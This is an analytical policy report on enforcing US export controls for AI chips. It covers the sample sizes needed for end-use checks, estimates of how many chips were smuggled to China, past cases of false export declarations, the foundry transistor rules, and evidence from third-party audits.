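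If 5 per cent of the chips are missing, an officer who picks 59 at random to check has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁹) of finding that at least one is missing. The number of checks needed depends heavily on how small a loss the officer wants to detect.

| Share of servers missing | Random picks for a 95 per cent chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 5 |
| 20 per cent | 14 |
| 10 per cent | 29 |
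| 5 per cent | 59 |
| 1 per cent | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 |

For large sites, the sample needed hardly depends on the number of servers. A site with 10,000 servers needs about the same sample as one with 1,000. A small site needs fewer picks because each one removes a noticeable share of the list. If five of 100 servers are missing, 45 picks are enough.

The formula holds only if the officer chooses which servers to inspect, from a list supplied by the exporter or manufacturer. If the buyer chooses, it will pick servers that are still there, and the officer will find none missing even after inspecting 1,000.

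The officer must also be able to tell a real server from a replica. If replicas have taken the place of the missing servers and the officer recognises a replica only a fifth of the time, the share detectable as missing falls from 5 to 1 per cent. The chance that 59 picks expose the fraud then falls from 95 to 45 per cent, and the officer would need 299 picks to bring it back to 95. An officer who reads only the labels might never spot a good replica, however large the sample. Asking the buyer to switch on the chosen machines would help more than enlarging the sample.

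Time also limits how many servers an officer can check. If finding and examining one server takes ten minutes, examining 59 takes almost ten hours. In a four-hour visit, the officer could examine 24 and would have a 71 per cent chance of finding a 5 per cent gap. That is still a good test, and most large diversions would involve more than 5 per cent of an order. In the Super Micro case, the alleged share was at least a fifth.

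### Estimates of chips reaching China

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an early model of the whole chip-smuggling trade in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). It estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The researchers simulated two smuggling routes many times, varying the uncertain numbers each time. In one route, shell companies buy small lots from resellers. In the other, cloud companies set up as fronts place large orders and send some of the chips on to China.

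CNAS took the inputs for its estimate from reported cases where it could, so the estimate depends on how typical those cases are. Separately, it found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can advertise chips they don't have, and different sellers can advertise the same chips.

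*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, covers a longer period and combines two methods. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same 8-bit computing speed. The first method starts from alleged diversions totalling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers that total to account for allegations that may be false or chips that never arrived, then raises it to account for unnoticed diversions. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each one handles, drawing on journalists' interviews. Selling these chips is legal in China, so sellers there have less reason to hide.

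The estimate of total smuggling depends most on the share assumed to have been detected. Epoch AI assumes that journalists and investigators have noticed about a quarter of the smuggled volume, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. There is no evidence from chip smuggling itself to show which rate is right. If 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China, the total would be about 160,000 with 80 per cent detection, 520,000 with 25 per cent and 1.3 million with 10 per cent.

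Two later studies use trade records. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. C4ADS searched trade data for shipments that named restricted Nvidia chips and found 50 that had gone through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China.

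| Estimate | What it measures | Central figure | Range | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | Reported cases are typical |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter, as reported by Epoch AI | H100-equivalents through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | The 2024 estimate from CNAS can be projected forward |
| Epoch AI, from alleged diversions | H100-equivalents through 2025 | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million | About a quarter of the volume has come to light |
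| Epoch AI, from resale in China | H100-equivalents through 2025 | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million | Sellers known to reporters indicate the size of the market |
| Epoch AI, combined | H100-equivalents through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Both of the above |
| Epoch AI, from customs data | Unexplained server trade from Malaysia, 2024–25 | $3.2 billion | None given | Smuggling explains the gap |
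| C4ADS | Documented shipments, 2023–25 | $13.4 million | A minimum | Counts only chips named in the records |

The estimates in the first five rows are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS, and all of them draw on many of the same news reports. The customs comparison is a more useful cross-check because it does not rely on informants or prosecutors. At $300,000 for an eight-chip server, $3.2 billion would buy about 85,000 chips, which is compatible with the larger estimates for a single route. But not every server contains AI chips, and trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as when goods pass through a third port and the two countries record different trading partners.

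Nvidia used to reject the premise of these estimates, and Tom's Hardware quoted it as saying that "there is no evidence of chip diversion". Since Huang's concession to the Senate, the disagreement has been about the scale of smuggling, and sceptics still have reason to question the estimates of it. Two allegations, one about Super Micro's customer and the other about Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the computing power on Epoch AI's list. The Megaspeed entry is the difference of about 50,000 chips between the company's reported imports and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia's staff catalogued at its sites. If the missing chips were found undiverted, for example in a Malaysian warehouse, the list's total computing power would fall by more than a third. Epoch AI's model allows for that possibility, which is partly why its range is so wide.

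### From smuggled chips to false certificates

Prosecutors have put a value on only a small part of this trade. *Four DOJ Cases Trace Nvidia Chip Smuggling to China* (Dennis, 2026) totals the figures in four federal cases at about $974 million. This total is only a rough guide because the cases measure different things. At the ratio of dollars to computing power that Epoch AI uses for the Super Micro servers, it equals about 55,000 H100-equivalents, or 8 per cent of Epoch AI's central estimate. Counting everything that Super Micro's customer bought, instead of only the $510 million that prosecutors specify, would raise the share to about 25 per cent.

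A comparison with total exports says more about certificates. Epoch AI's 660,000 H100-equivalents are roughly 3 per cent of the world's stock, which implies a stock of about 22 million. By the group's estimate, 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. That leaves about 18 per cent, or 4 million H100-equivalents, for the rest of the world. If buyers originally declared the smuggled chips for use in those other countries, the share of declared computing power that went to China instead is

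660,000 ÷ (4,000,000 + 660,000) ≈ 14 per cent.

Epoch AI's range of 290,000 to 1.6 million implies that smuggling accounted for 7 to 29 per cent of the computing power sold outside the United States and China. This estimate is crude because the figures for the stock and for the national shares cover slightly different periods, and some smuggled chips left the United States under false descriptions without any foreign end-user statement. Still, it suggests that declarations failed for a substantial part of that computing power. The share was probably higher in Southeast Asia, since the total includes Europe and Japan, where there is less evidence of diversion.

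The share of certificates that are false could be far lower than the share of chips that are diverted. If 1 per cent of buyers divert everything they buy, and each of them buys 16 times as much as an honest buyer, they divert 14 per cent of the chips. The known cases fit this pattern, with two customers accounting for most of the alleged volume. A policy that relies on buyers' statements could therefore fail to control a seventh of the computing power it was meant to cover, even if 99 of every 100 statements are true.

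BIS could use some of its checks on a random sample of certificates to estimate how often they are false and how much computing power is diverted. If 299 randomly chosen certificates all proved true, BIS could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all certificates were false. Checking that many would take about a sixth of the checks it made in fiscal year 2025. To estimate the computing power diverted, BIS would select certificates with probability proportional to the number of chips they cover.

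BIS has resisted the more modest step of working out how many high-risk shipments it needs to check. When the inspector general recommended this, BIS replied that an arbitrary number could make officers rush. That is a reasonable worry about quotas, but a random sample would only require BIS to change how it chooses some of its targets. BIS would detect fewer violations, because officers would spend part of their time on buyers nobody suspects, but it would learn how often an unsuspected buyer's statement is false, which none of its current figures measure.

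## Enforcement over other dual-use goods

Firms made false export declarations long before AI chips existed. Governments have caught firms lying about machine tools, computers, telecoms equipment and design software. These cases help show whether AI servers are unusually hard to control, or whether signed statements are a weak safeguard for valuable goods in general.

The failures took several forms. A buyer may lie to a seller that believes it. A seller may have good reason to doubt a buyer but deliberately avoid finding out more, which lawyers call wilful blindness. A firm may also misread the rules in good faith and certify something that is wrong. In some of the largest cases, the exporter knew the truth and lied to the government.

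### Machine tools for the Soviet navy

Under a deal dated April 1981, Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company half-owned by Toshiba, supplied the Soviet Union with four machines for milling ship propellers for $17.4 million. Each could cut along nine axes at once. COCOM, the committee that coordinated Western allies' exports to communist countries, prohibited the export of machine tools with three or more independent axes. Toshiba Machine therefore told Japan's trade ministry that the machines had two axes and were going to a civilian electricity facility in Leningrad, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls and told its own government that they were for less capable machines. Both governments approved the exports.

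Japan's regulators trusted firms to file truthful licence applications largely out of habit. The system had worked "without major controversy for over three decades", according to the National Academies, but that record was poor evidence of honesty. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reported what Norwegian police found after it emerged that Toshiba Machine had sold the Soviet Union eight advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls. French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviets 140 such machines over ten years.

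An engineer could have exposed the main lie by counting the machines' axes before they left Japan. Officials can check a false description of goods at the factory, but a falsely declared end user is usually in another country.

Accounts differ on what exposed the sale. In one, an employee of the small trading company that had introduced the parties tried to blackmail his colleagues and Toshiba Machine, and eventually contacted COCOM. In the other, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and combined this with other evidence. The public uproar came in March 1987, about six years after the first deal.

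By then, Japan's three-year time limit for prosecuting anyone over the sale of the machines had passed. A Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives over parts and software supplied later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. The executives received suspended sentences, and the company was fined about $15,700, less than 0.1 per cent of the price of the first four machines. A one-year ban on exports to communist countries cost the company far more, over $100 million according to King's College London, although the government later lifted the ban for China.

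The Christian Science Monitor reported that an outside law firm investigating for Toshiba found that the highest level of Toshiba Machine had approved the sales. Toshiba, the parent company, denied knowing about them. Nobody had deceived Toshiba Machine about its customer, so better customer checks would not have prevented the sales.

Japan raised both the maximum sentence and the time limit to five years. Officials began screening applications up to three times, and a weekly council of senior officials decided on the most sensitive goods. These changes at first delayed approvals by several months (The Christian Science Monitor). More screening helps if one reviewer has independent information about the machine, but three people who read the same false description may all believe it. The Reagan administration opposed bills in Congress to punish the two companies, arguing in a document held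 by the Reagan Library (1987) that "the real problem" was weak national control systems.

### Computers for Pakistan's nuclear agency

Obaidullah Syed owned a computer business in Pakistan and another in Chicago. A federal agent's complaint, *United States of America v. Obaidullah Syed* (Green, 2020), alleged that Syed's companies exported computer equipment to prohibited Pakistani organisations four times between May 2002 and September 2015, and caused US export filings to list false recipients. One of the alleged customers was the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, which the United States had put on the Entity List in 1998 after Pakistan's nuclear tests. Syed later pleaded guilty to conspiracy, which does not establish everything in the complaint, and in 2022 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

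According to the complaint, compliance staff at a Californian manufacturer noticed in May 2004 that Syed's company was buying a lot of demonstration equipment. A sales representative asked Syed to declare that the latest order was for demonstration only, and sent suggested wording that included a sentence naming the customers who would see the equipment. Syed returned the declaration without that sentence, so it gave the manufacturer no customer names to check.

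In January 2009, the same manufacturer told Syed that the commission was a prohibited end user. It said that exports to an affiliated institute needed a licence if they would benefit the commission, and that it would not apply for one. The customer check had worked as intended. In 2014, however, another Californian manufacturer made Syed's company a distributor after he signed a letter promising to comply with export law. A January 2016 presentation by the commission's computing staff mentioned machines from both manufacturers. The first manufacturer's warning to Syed did not protect the second, just as server makers may never have heard about Nvidia's block on Megaspeed.

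The signed agreements became useful once investigators had other evidence. Agents searched email accounts under warrants, and the complaint cites the agreements and emails as evidence that Syed knew the licensing rules. The investigation was still slow. Agents interviewed him at Chicago's airport in July 2015 and obtained their first email warrants on September 3, but the last alleged export took place about two weeks later. The complaint followed in 2020, 18 years after the first alleged export.

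On this account, the sellers were mostly victims of a buyer's lie. The 2004 exchange is more ambiguous, because the seller had noticed something odd and a member of its own sales team drafted the reassuring answer.

### Exporters that lied, and one that misread the rule

The case of ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, shows that a firm may keep lying even after admitting a crime. In March 2012, Reuters reported that ZTE had sold American products to Iran's largest telecoms company as part of a surveillance system, citing ZTE's own packing list. During the US investigation that followed, ZTE said it had stopped such sales when it had actually resumed them. It also hid data from accountants its own lawyers had hired. ZTE pleaded guilty in March 2017 and agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion.

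ZTE had also assured BIS that it had disciplined, or would discipline, the employees responsible. When BIS asked for details in early 2018, more than a year after the first such assurance, the company admitted that it had paid nearly all of them their full bonuses. A quick check of the payroll would have revealed this. BIS cut ZTE off from American goods, and the company soon halted its main operations. BIS lifted the ban after ZTE paid another $1 billion, replaced its board and accepted an outside compliance team that BIS would choose.

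In one of the largest recent settlements, Cadence Design Systems, an American company that makes software and hardware for designing chips, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty to conspiracy and pay more than $140 million. For years, its Chinese subsidiary had supplied a customer called Central South CAD Center, an alias for a Chinese military university that the United States had put on the Entity List in February 2015. Some employees in China knew who the customer was, and one told colleagues to use the university's name only in Chinese characters.

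In the Cadence case, the compliance staff at headquarters were deceived by their own colleagues. Screening the customer's alias against a blacklist would have found nothing unless the alias was listed, but an engineer who visited the customer to install equipment would have known where he was. The case therefore resembles the alleged conduct at Super Micro more than an ordinary lie by a buyer, although it involved quite different software and hardware.

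Seagate, an American hard drive maker, is the clearest example of a disputed reading of the rules. In August 2020, the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to more of the goods that Huawei buys. Seagate concluded that its drives were not covered, said publicly that it would keep supplying Huawei, and did so for about a year, while its two main competitors stopped. BIS decided that Seagate had broken the rule and in 2023 fined it $300 million for supplying more than $1.1 billion worth of drives (Claims Journal (2025)). Seagate said it had believed it was complying.

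An end-user statement would not have changed the outcome, since everyone knew the buyer was Huawei. It is harder to judge whether Seagate made an honest mistake. It acted openly, which a firm would be unlikely to do if it thought it was breaking the law. But the mistake was profitable because Huawei had no other large supplier, and the caution of Seagate's competitors should have prompted it to ask BIS for a ruling.

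BIS estimated that the fine was more than twice Seagate's net profit on the sales. Under Becker's formula, if a fine is twice the gain, breaking the rules is still profitable when the chance of punishment is below 50 per cent. The statutory maximum of about $2.2 billion would have been a much stronger deterrent.

### Western chips in Russian weapons

In August 2022, the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, reported that 27 Russian weapons and military systems contained at least 450 kinds of foreign-made components, most of them from American companies. Russia could have bought many of these before it invaded Ukraine that February, but missiles it built after the invasion also contained Western chips.

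Most of these chips were ordinary parts that also go into cars and household appliances. Manufacturers sold them to distributors, which sold them to trading companies, and many of the later buyers had never dealt with the manufacturer. Since March 2024, the European Union has required exporters to ban re-export to Russia in many contracts for sensitive goods. The clause binds the first foreign buyer. If that buyer sells to a local company that resells to Russia, the exporter has at most a claim against its own customer, and must first find out about the resale.

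The evidence came from investigators who took apart weapons recovered from the battlefield, read the markings on the chips and asked the manufacturers to identify the buyers. In 2024, a US Senate subcommittee criticised four American chipmakers for doing too little to audit their distributors. The trade therefore seems to have involved both buyers who lied and sellers who did not check carefully, though a chip's markings cannot show which was responsible for a particular sale. Prosecutors have convicted some of the traders, but the manufacturers have mostly avoided penalties.

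AI servers should be easier to control than these parts. A single trading company can fill a suitcase with cheap chips, whereas the known AI cases involve machines that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each and go to a fairly small number of buyers. But the profit on each diverted server is also much larger, which creates a stronger incentive to produce convincing paperwork.

### The TSMC chips in Huawei's processor

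The closest precedent involves AI chips themselves, at an earlier stage of production. In autumn 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die (the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits) made by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). US rules barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, according to people quoted by Reuters in the South China Morning Post.

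TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied having a direct business relationship with Huawei and sent TSMC a report to support this, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. The US government blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025 (Verdict).

TSMC reportedly made nearly 3 million of the Huawei-linked chips (TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei*). In October 2024, TSMC said it was in contact with the Commerce Department and had no indication that it was under investigation (heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*). By April 2025, Reuters' sources were saying that TSMC was under investigation and could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

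If $1 billion were the maximum fine, set at twice the transaction value, the chips would have been worth about $500 million, or roughly $170 each. That is just over 0.5 per cent of TSMC's 2024 revenue of about $90 billion. TSMC therefore had little reason to break the law knowingly, and the most likely explanation is that the buyer lied. But the press reports do not describe what Sophgo told TSMC about the chip's performance or its final customer, so carelessness by TSMC cannot be ruled out.

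The table compares the cases by what exposed them and how long that took.

| Case | Main failure | What exposed it | Time from first known sale to exposure | Financial penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba Machine | Exporter lied to its government | An insider or US intelligence | About 6 years | Fine of about $15,700; a ban that cost over $100 million |
| Syed | Buyer lied to sellers | Emails supplied much of the evidence; first trigger unclear | At least 13 years, on the complaint's account | Small beside the company cases |
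| ZTE | Exporter lied to US agencies | A packing list, then a request for staff records | About 2 years to the first report | Up to $1.19 billion, then $1 billion more |
| Cadence | Local staff hid the buyer's identity | First trigger unclear | Several years | More than $140 million |
| Seagate | Firm misread the rule | The firm's own announcement | Almost none | $300 million |
| TSMC and Sophgo | Probably a lie by the buyer | A laboratory took apart the product | Unknown | Possibly $1 billion or more, as of April 2025 |

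In cases where we know what exposed the violation, it was usually something other than the certificate, such as a packing list, an informer or a chip. The alleged Super Micro scheme lasted about 22 months before BIS froze shipments, a shorter time than in the Toshiba Machine or Syed cases. Self-certification therefore does not seem to work unusually badly for AI chips. However, the faster exposure may be because AI chips attract much more attention from journalists and investigators than milling machines did in 1981.

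### The presumption that a chip is controlled

Before the Huawei discovery, a foundry could rely largely on what a designer said about a chip. Under a red flag introduced in 2023, foundries were to investigate any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors use. The Bureau of Industry and Security later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limit, and that the red flag gave foundries no guidance on such chips. Some foundries could not check a chip themselves because their contracts prohibited them from analysing the customer's design file.

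Under the foundry rule of January 2025, logic chips made with the 16/14-nanometre process or a more advanced one are presumed to be AI chips for data centres. They need a licence for export to any destination unless a foundry or packaging company overcomes that presumption. BIS decided that relying solely on a statement from the end user or another party to the deal was "not sufficient".

The 2025 rule gave foundries and packagers three ways to overcome the presumption.

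| Route | Condition | Whose word it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted designer | BIS has approved the designer, or the designer is "authorized": headquartered in Taiwan or certain partner countries, without a parent company in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, and willing to supply information for reports to BIS | The designer's, after vetting or with reporting |
| Foundry packaging | The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the embargoed countries, and confirms that the finished product is below a transistor limit | The foundry's |
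| Approved packager | A packaging company that BIS has approved confirms the same thing | The packager's |

The limit is 30 billion transistors. For products without high-bandwidth memory, it rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. To estimate the number on one die, the foundry multiplies the density of its manufacturing process by the area of the die. If a process fits 90 million transistors into each square millimetre, a die of 300 square millimetres has

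90 million × 300 = 27 billion transistors,

which is below the limit. But a finished product containing two such dies has 54 billion. That is why the rule counts transistors in the packaged product, and why it matters who does the packaging.

A foundry's statement about a chip's transistors is more reliable than the designer's. The foundry knows its own process and the size of the die, so it doesn't have to ask the designer for either. It is still a private firm, but it has measured the product and usually gains less from a false answer than the designer does.

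Under the rule, the foundry must complete a vetting form for each authorised designer and send BIS a sales report every quarter. The form asks, for example, whether a freight company is the final destination or whether anyone appears to be paying too much. Any "yes" that the foundry cannot explain counts as a red flag. BIS receives regular information about customers that it has not vetted itself.

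BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple, and 24 packaging companies. The packaging companies included TSMC, even though a die it made had been found in Huawei's processor only months earlier. Approval therefore didn't require a clean record. Approving TSMC may still be reasonable, because it can count transistors reliably even if it misjudged a customer.

### How the November 2026 rule narrowed the exits

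The transistor limit did not determine who ultimately received a chip. In June 2026, two US senators from different parties urged the administration to stop contract chipmakers from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, according to The Star's *US lawmakers urge tighter rules on contract chipmakers* (2026).

The November rule removes the two routes based on counting transistors for designers that are located in, or have their ultimate parent in, a listed country of concern such as China or Russia, or one of the five countries newly subject to chip licensing, according to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report in a South Korean technology newspaper. Only the trusted-designer route remains for them. The rule aims to stop Chinese-owned front companies in Southeast Asia from having AI chips made in South Korea or Taiwan in pieces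 small enough to pass the count.

Under the 2025 definition, a designer headquartered in Singapore or Malaysia cannot be "authorized", so in practice either the designer must get approval from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) or the foundry must obtain a licence. BIS says this gives the US government "critical oversight" of such companies. Officials must now review the designer before a foundry can ship, instead of leaving the decision to the foundry and packager.

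The change also gives up some of the advantage of the original rule, which relied on a transistor count that a foundry can measure. Approval now depends on ownership, past compliance and business plans, and much of that information comes from the applicant. The new test is still probably better for detecting front companies, because even an accurate transistor count doesn't show who owns the designer, but it depends on BIS investigating ownership thoroughly.

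The agency's capacity is also a concern. After April 13, 2026, designers were due to have to apply for approval, and would then keep authorised status for only 180 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31, partly to give the agency more time to process applications. The agency expected the extension to produce about 20 more approved designers. An honest start-up in one of the five countries may therefore wait months for permission to have an ordinary chip made. The South Korean report warned that Samsung's foundry business and the country's packaging companies could lose orders as a result.

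### Firms that stopped or came forward

Some firms in these cases refused to make restricted sales. Seagate's competitors stopped supplying Huawei because of the same rule that Seagate misread, and Syed's first supplier refused to seek a licence for a prohibited customer.

The best evidence that a compliance programme can also expose a lie comes from MilliporeSigma, an American supplier of laboratory chemicals. For years, a buyer posed as a member of a research laboratory at a large Florida university and sent the company's products to China under false descriptions. A MilliporeSigma salesperson helped him. The company's compliance staff noticed suspicious orders, and MilliporeSigma reported the matter to the Justice Department a week after hiring outside lawyers, before finishing its own investigation. In May 2024, the department announced that the buyer and the salesperson had pleaded guilty,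 and it declined to prosecute the company.

As in the Super Micro allegations, someone on the selling side was helping the buyer. But at MilliporeSigma, compliance staff became suspicious, and the company reported the matter to the authorities and benefited from doing so. The compliance programme worked, but only after the scheme had run for about seven years.

Voluntary disclosure can also reduce civil fines. Under BIS's guidelines, the starting point for a fine in an egregious case is at most half the statutory maximum if the firm reported itself. On a $100 million sale, that lowers the starting point from as much as $200 million to at most $100 million. But none of the lying buyers described here reported themselves, so disclosure seems better at revealing mistakes and rogue employees than at revealing front companies.

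Governments have also tried to identify trustworthy buyers in advance. BIS's validated end-user scheme allows American exporters to ship certain goods to approved foreign sites without individual licences. BIS extended the scheme to data centres in October 2024, and the host country must assure the US government that the technology will be safe and secure, according to Export Compliance Daily. In 2025, BIS withdrew validated end-user status from Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese factories. It said it was closing a loophole and did not accuse either company of diverting goods.

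That is mildly encouraging, since these were large factories in China with years of privileged access to American equipment. But it does not prove that the failure rate is low, because a scheme that selects established manufacturers should have few violations even if its inspections are weak. Japan's licensing system also looked sound for three decades.

Trusted status gives a company something to lose. According to a document released by the CIA (1987), after the Toshiba scandal the United States audited Toshiba's internal controls and declined to renew its American affiliate's distribution licence, which had allowed repeated shipments without separate approvals. But a cloud company founded last year has no track record to justify BIS granting it such a privilege.

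## Third-party audits: field experiments and proposals for AI hardware

A new cloud company has no track record for officials to trust, but an outsider can still count its servers. Many companies already pay outsiders to check their accounts, food safety or pollution. The weakness of these third-party audits is that firms usually hire their own auditors, and a firm with something to hide would prefer a lenient one. Economists measured the effect of this conflict of interest in an experiment with factories in western India.

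### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, many polluting plants in the state of Gujarat have had to hire a certified private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. But plants and auditors both said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which is less than it cost to take the measurements.

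*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed the audit rules for a randomly chosen half of the 473 eligible plants around two cities. The other half went on hiring their own auditors. In the reformed half, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool. The fee was about $900, nearly twice what the other plants paid. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings closely matched the colleges'.

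Near the end of that year, the colleges also took readings at plants that hired their own auditors, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with re-checks in both halves of the sample.

| | Plant hires the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to re-checks | 56 per cent | 62 per cent |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85 per cent | 67 per cent |
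| Share of violations that auditors reported as compliant | 65 per cent | 14 per cent |
| Chance that a passing report hid a violation | 34 per cent | 8 per cent |

The last two rows follow from the first two, assuming auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation. When plants hired their own auditors, a pass lowered the chance of a violation only from 44 to 34 per cent, so it gave the regulator little information. Under the reformed system, a pass lowered the chance from 38 to 8 per cent.

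Several audit firms worked in both halves at once and reported more pollution where the plant was not paying them, so better auditors do not explain the difference. The reform also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution in the reformed half was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the other half, mainly because the dirtiest plants had reduced their pollution. Those plants faced the harshest penalties from the regulator, which had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment.

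The researchers introduced the changes together, including random assignment, re-checks and the higher fee, so nobody knows how much any one of them would achieve alone. About three in ten plants filed no audit report, and the reform did not clearly change that share.

AI servers would be easier to audit than pollution in one respect, because a chip with a given serial number is either in the building or not. Pollution varies from day to day, so two honest inspectors can get different readings. But servers, unlike factories, are easy to move. A diverter could ship them away after an honest audit, so a re-check two weeks later would not show whether the auditor had lied. Re-checks would need to follow within a day or two. BIS also has less power over a data centre in Malaysia than Gujarat's regulator has over a local dye works, because it can cut off the supply of chips but not the electricity.

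### Income that someone else reports

A tax experiment in Denmark compared people's own statements with information from others. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) used a representative sample of over 40,000 taxpayers. Tax officials thoroughly audited a random half and deliberately did not audit the rest. In the working-paper version, the evasion rate was 0.3 per cent for income that a third party, such as an employer or bank, had also reported to the authorities, compared with 37 per cent for income that only the taxpayer reported.

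Third parties reported 95 per cent of all income. The remaining 5 per cent therefore accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the evasion:

(5 × 0.37) ÷ (5 × 0.37 + 95 × 0.003) ≈ 87 per cent.

NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* concludes that Danes evade little tax mainly because third-party reporting makes cheating difficult, and much less because they are reluctant to cheat. This is plausible, but the experiment randomised who was audited, not whether their income was self-reported or reported by third parties. People who want to evade tax may choose self-employment, which would make the evasion rate for self-reported income look higher than it would if types of income were assigned at random. On the other hand, auditors cannot find all hidden income, so the true rate could be above 37 per cent.

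An end-user statement resembles self-reported income. A server maker's list of serial numbers, a freight company's delivery record or a landlord's electricity bill would be the equivalent of a bank's report if it were sent directly to BIS. The comparison is weaker across borders, because a landlord in Johor usually has no duty to report to BIS and wants to keep its tenant, whereas a Danish bank must report to the Danish tax office and gains little if its customer lies. Sellers may not be independent either, if the allegations about Super Micro's staff are true.

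Kleven and colleagues (2010) also found that taxpayers declared substantially more self-reported income after an audit. Letters threatening an audit had a similar effect, which was larger when the stated probability of an audit was higher. BIS could likewise announce the share of data centres that auditors will visit each year, as the theory of inspection games recommends. This would do little to deter a shell company that buys hardware once and then closes.

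### Evidence from factory and environmental audits

Western brands often require their suppliers' factories to pass audits of working conditions. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 such audits in 66 countries. According to a later summary with the same title (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2021), auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when the audit team had visited that supplier before, had less experience or training, or was all male.

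Nobody re-checked these factories, so the study can't show whether the auditors were lenient or the factories were better. A team should find fewer problems on its second visit if the supplier fixed those it found on the first. But auditors told Human Rights Watch about requests to delete findings or to report serious ones only orally. Together with the Gujarat results, this makes leniency the more likely explanation for why findings depend on who pays. For data centres, this suggests rotating the audit teams and not having the operator pay them.

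Research on firms that police themselves is somewhat more encouraging. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that compliance improved at American facilities after they reported their own environmental violations and promised to monitor themselves. In a 2010 study of plants under the Clean Air Act, the same researchers found that firms kept such promises more often where regulators inspected heavily, and less often if they had a poor record. The firms volunteered, so they may have been more conscientious to begin with. Self-policing seems to work alongside inspections, but there is little reason to expect it from a buyer that ordered chips intending to divert them.

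### Independent inspections of data centres

The most developed proposal for AI hardware is *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* (Aarne and Grunewald, 2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It would require importers of certain goods to hire a BIS-accredited audit firm. The auditor could be an accounting firm, a testing company such as SGS or a new specialist. It would visit data centres at random, check that the number of servers matched expectations and examine a few closely. BIS would approve each auditor's plan and could penalise auditors that did not follow it.

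Aarne and Grunewald estimate that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. At that rate, four million chips would need 3,360 inspections a year, nearly twice the number of end-use checks that BIS completed for all goods in fiscal year 2025. Aarne and Grunewald also estimate that BIS would need only 6 to 14 staff to oversee the auditors, but they call this figure highly uncertain.

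The weak point is that the importer hires the auditor. Accreditation alone would not fix this, since Gujarat's auditors also had certificates they could lose. BIS could instead collect a fixed fee from importers, assign auditors at random and have a second firm repeat a fifth of the inspections. It could test the idea by assigning auditors to a random half of new licence holders and letting the others choose their own. Re-checks in both groups would show whether the Gujarat result holds for servers.

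*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes what an inspector should do on site. The operator sends an inventory, a floor plan and the names of the staff who will accompany the visit. The inspector checks those people's credentials, compares a random sample of serial numbers with official records, looks for tampered labels and confirms that the machines work. The credential check is a response to the Super Micro indictment, which alleges that one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection.

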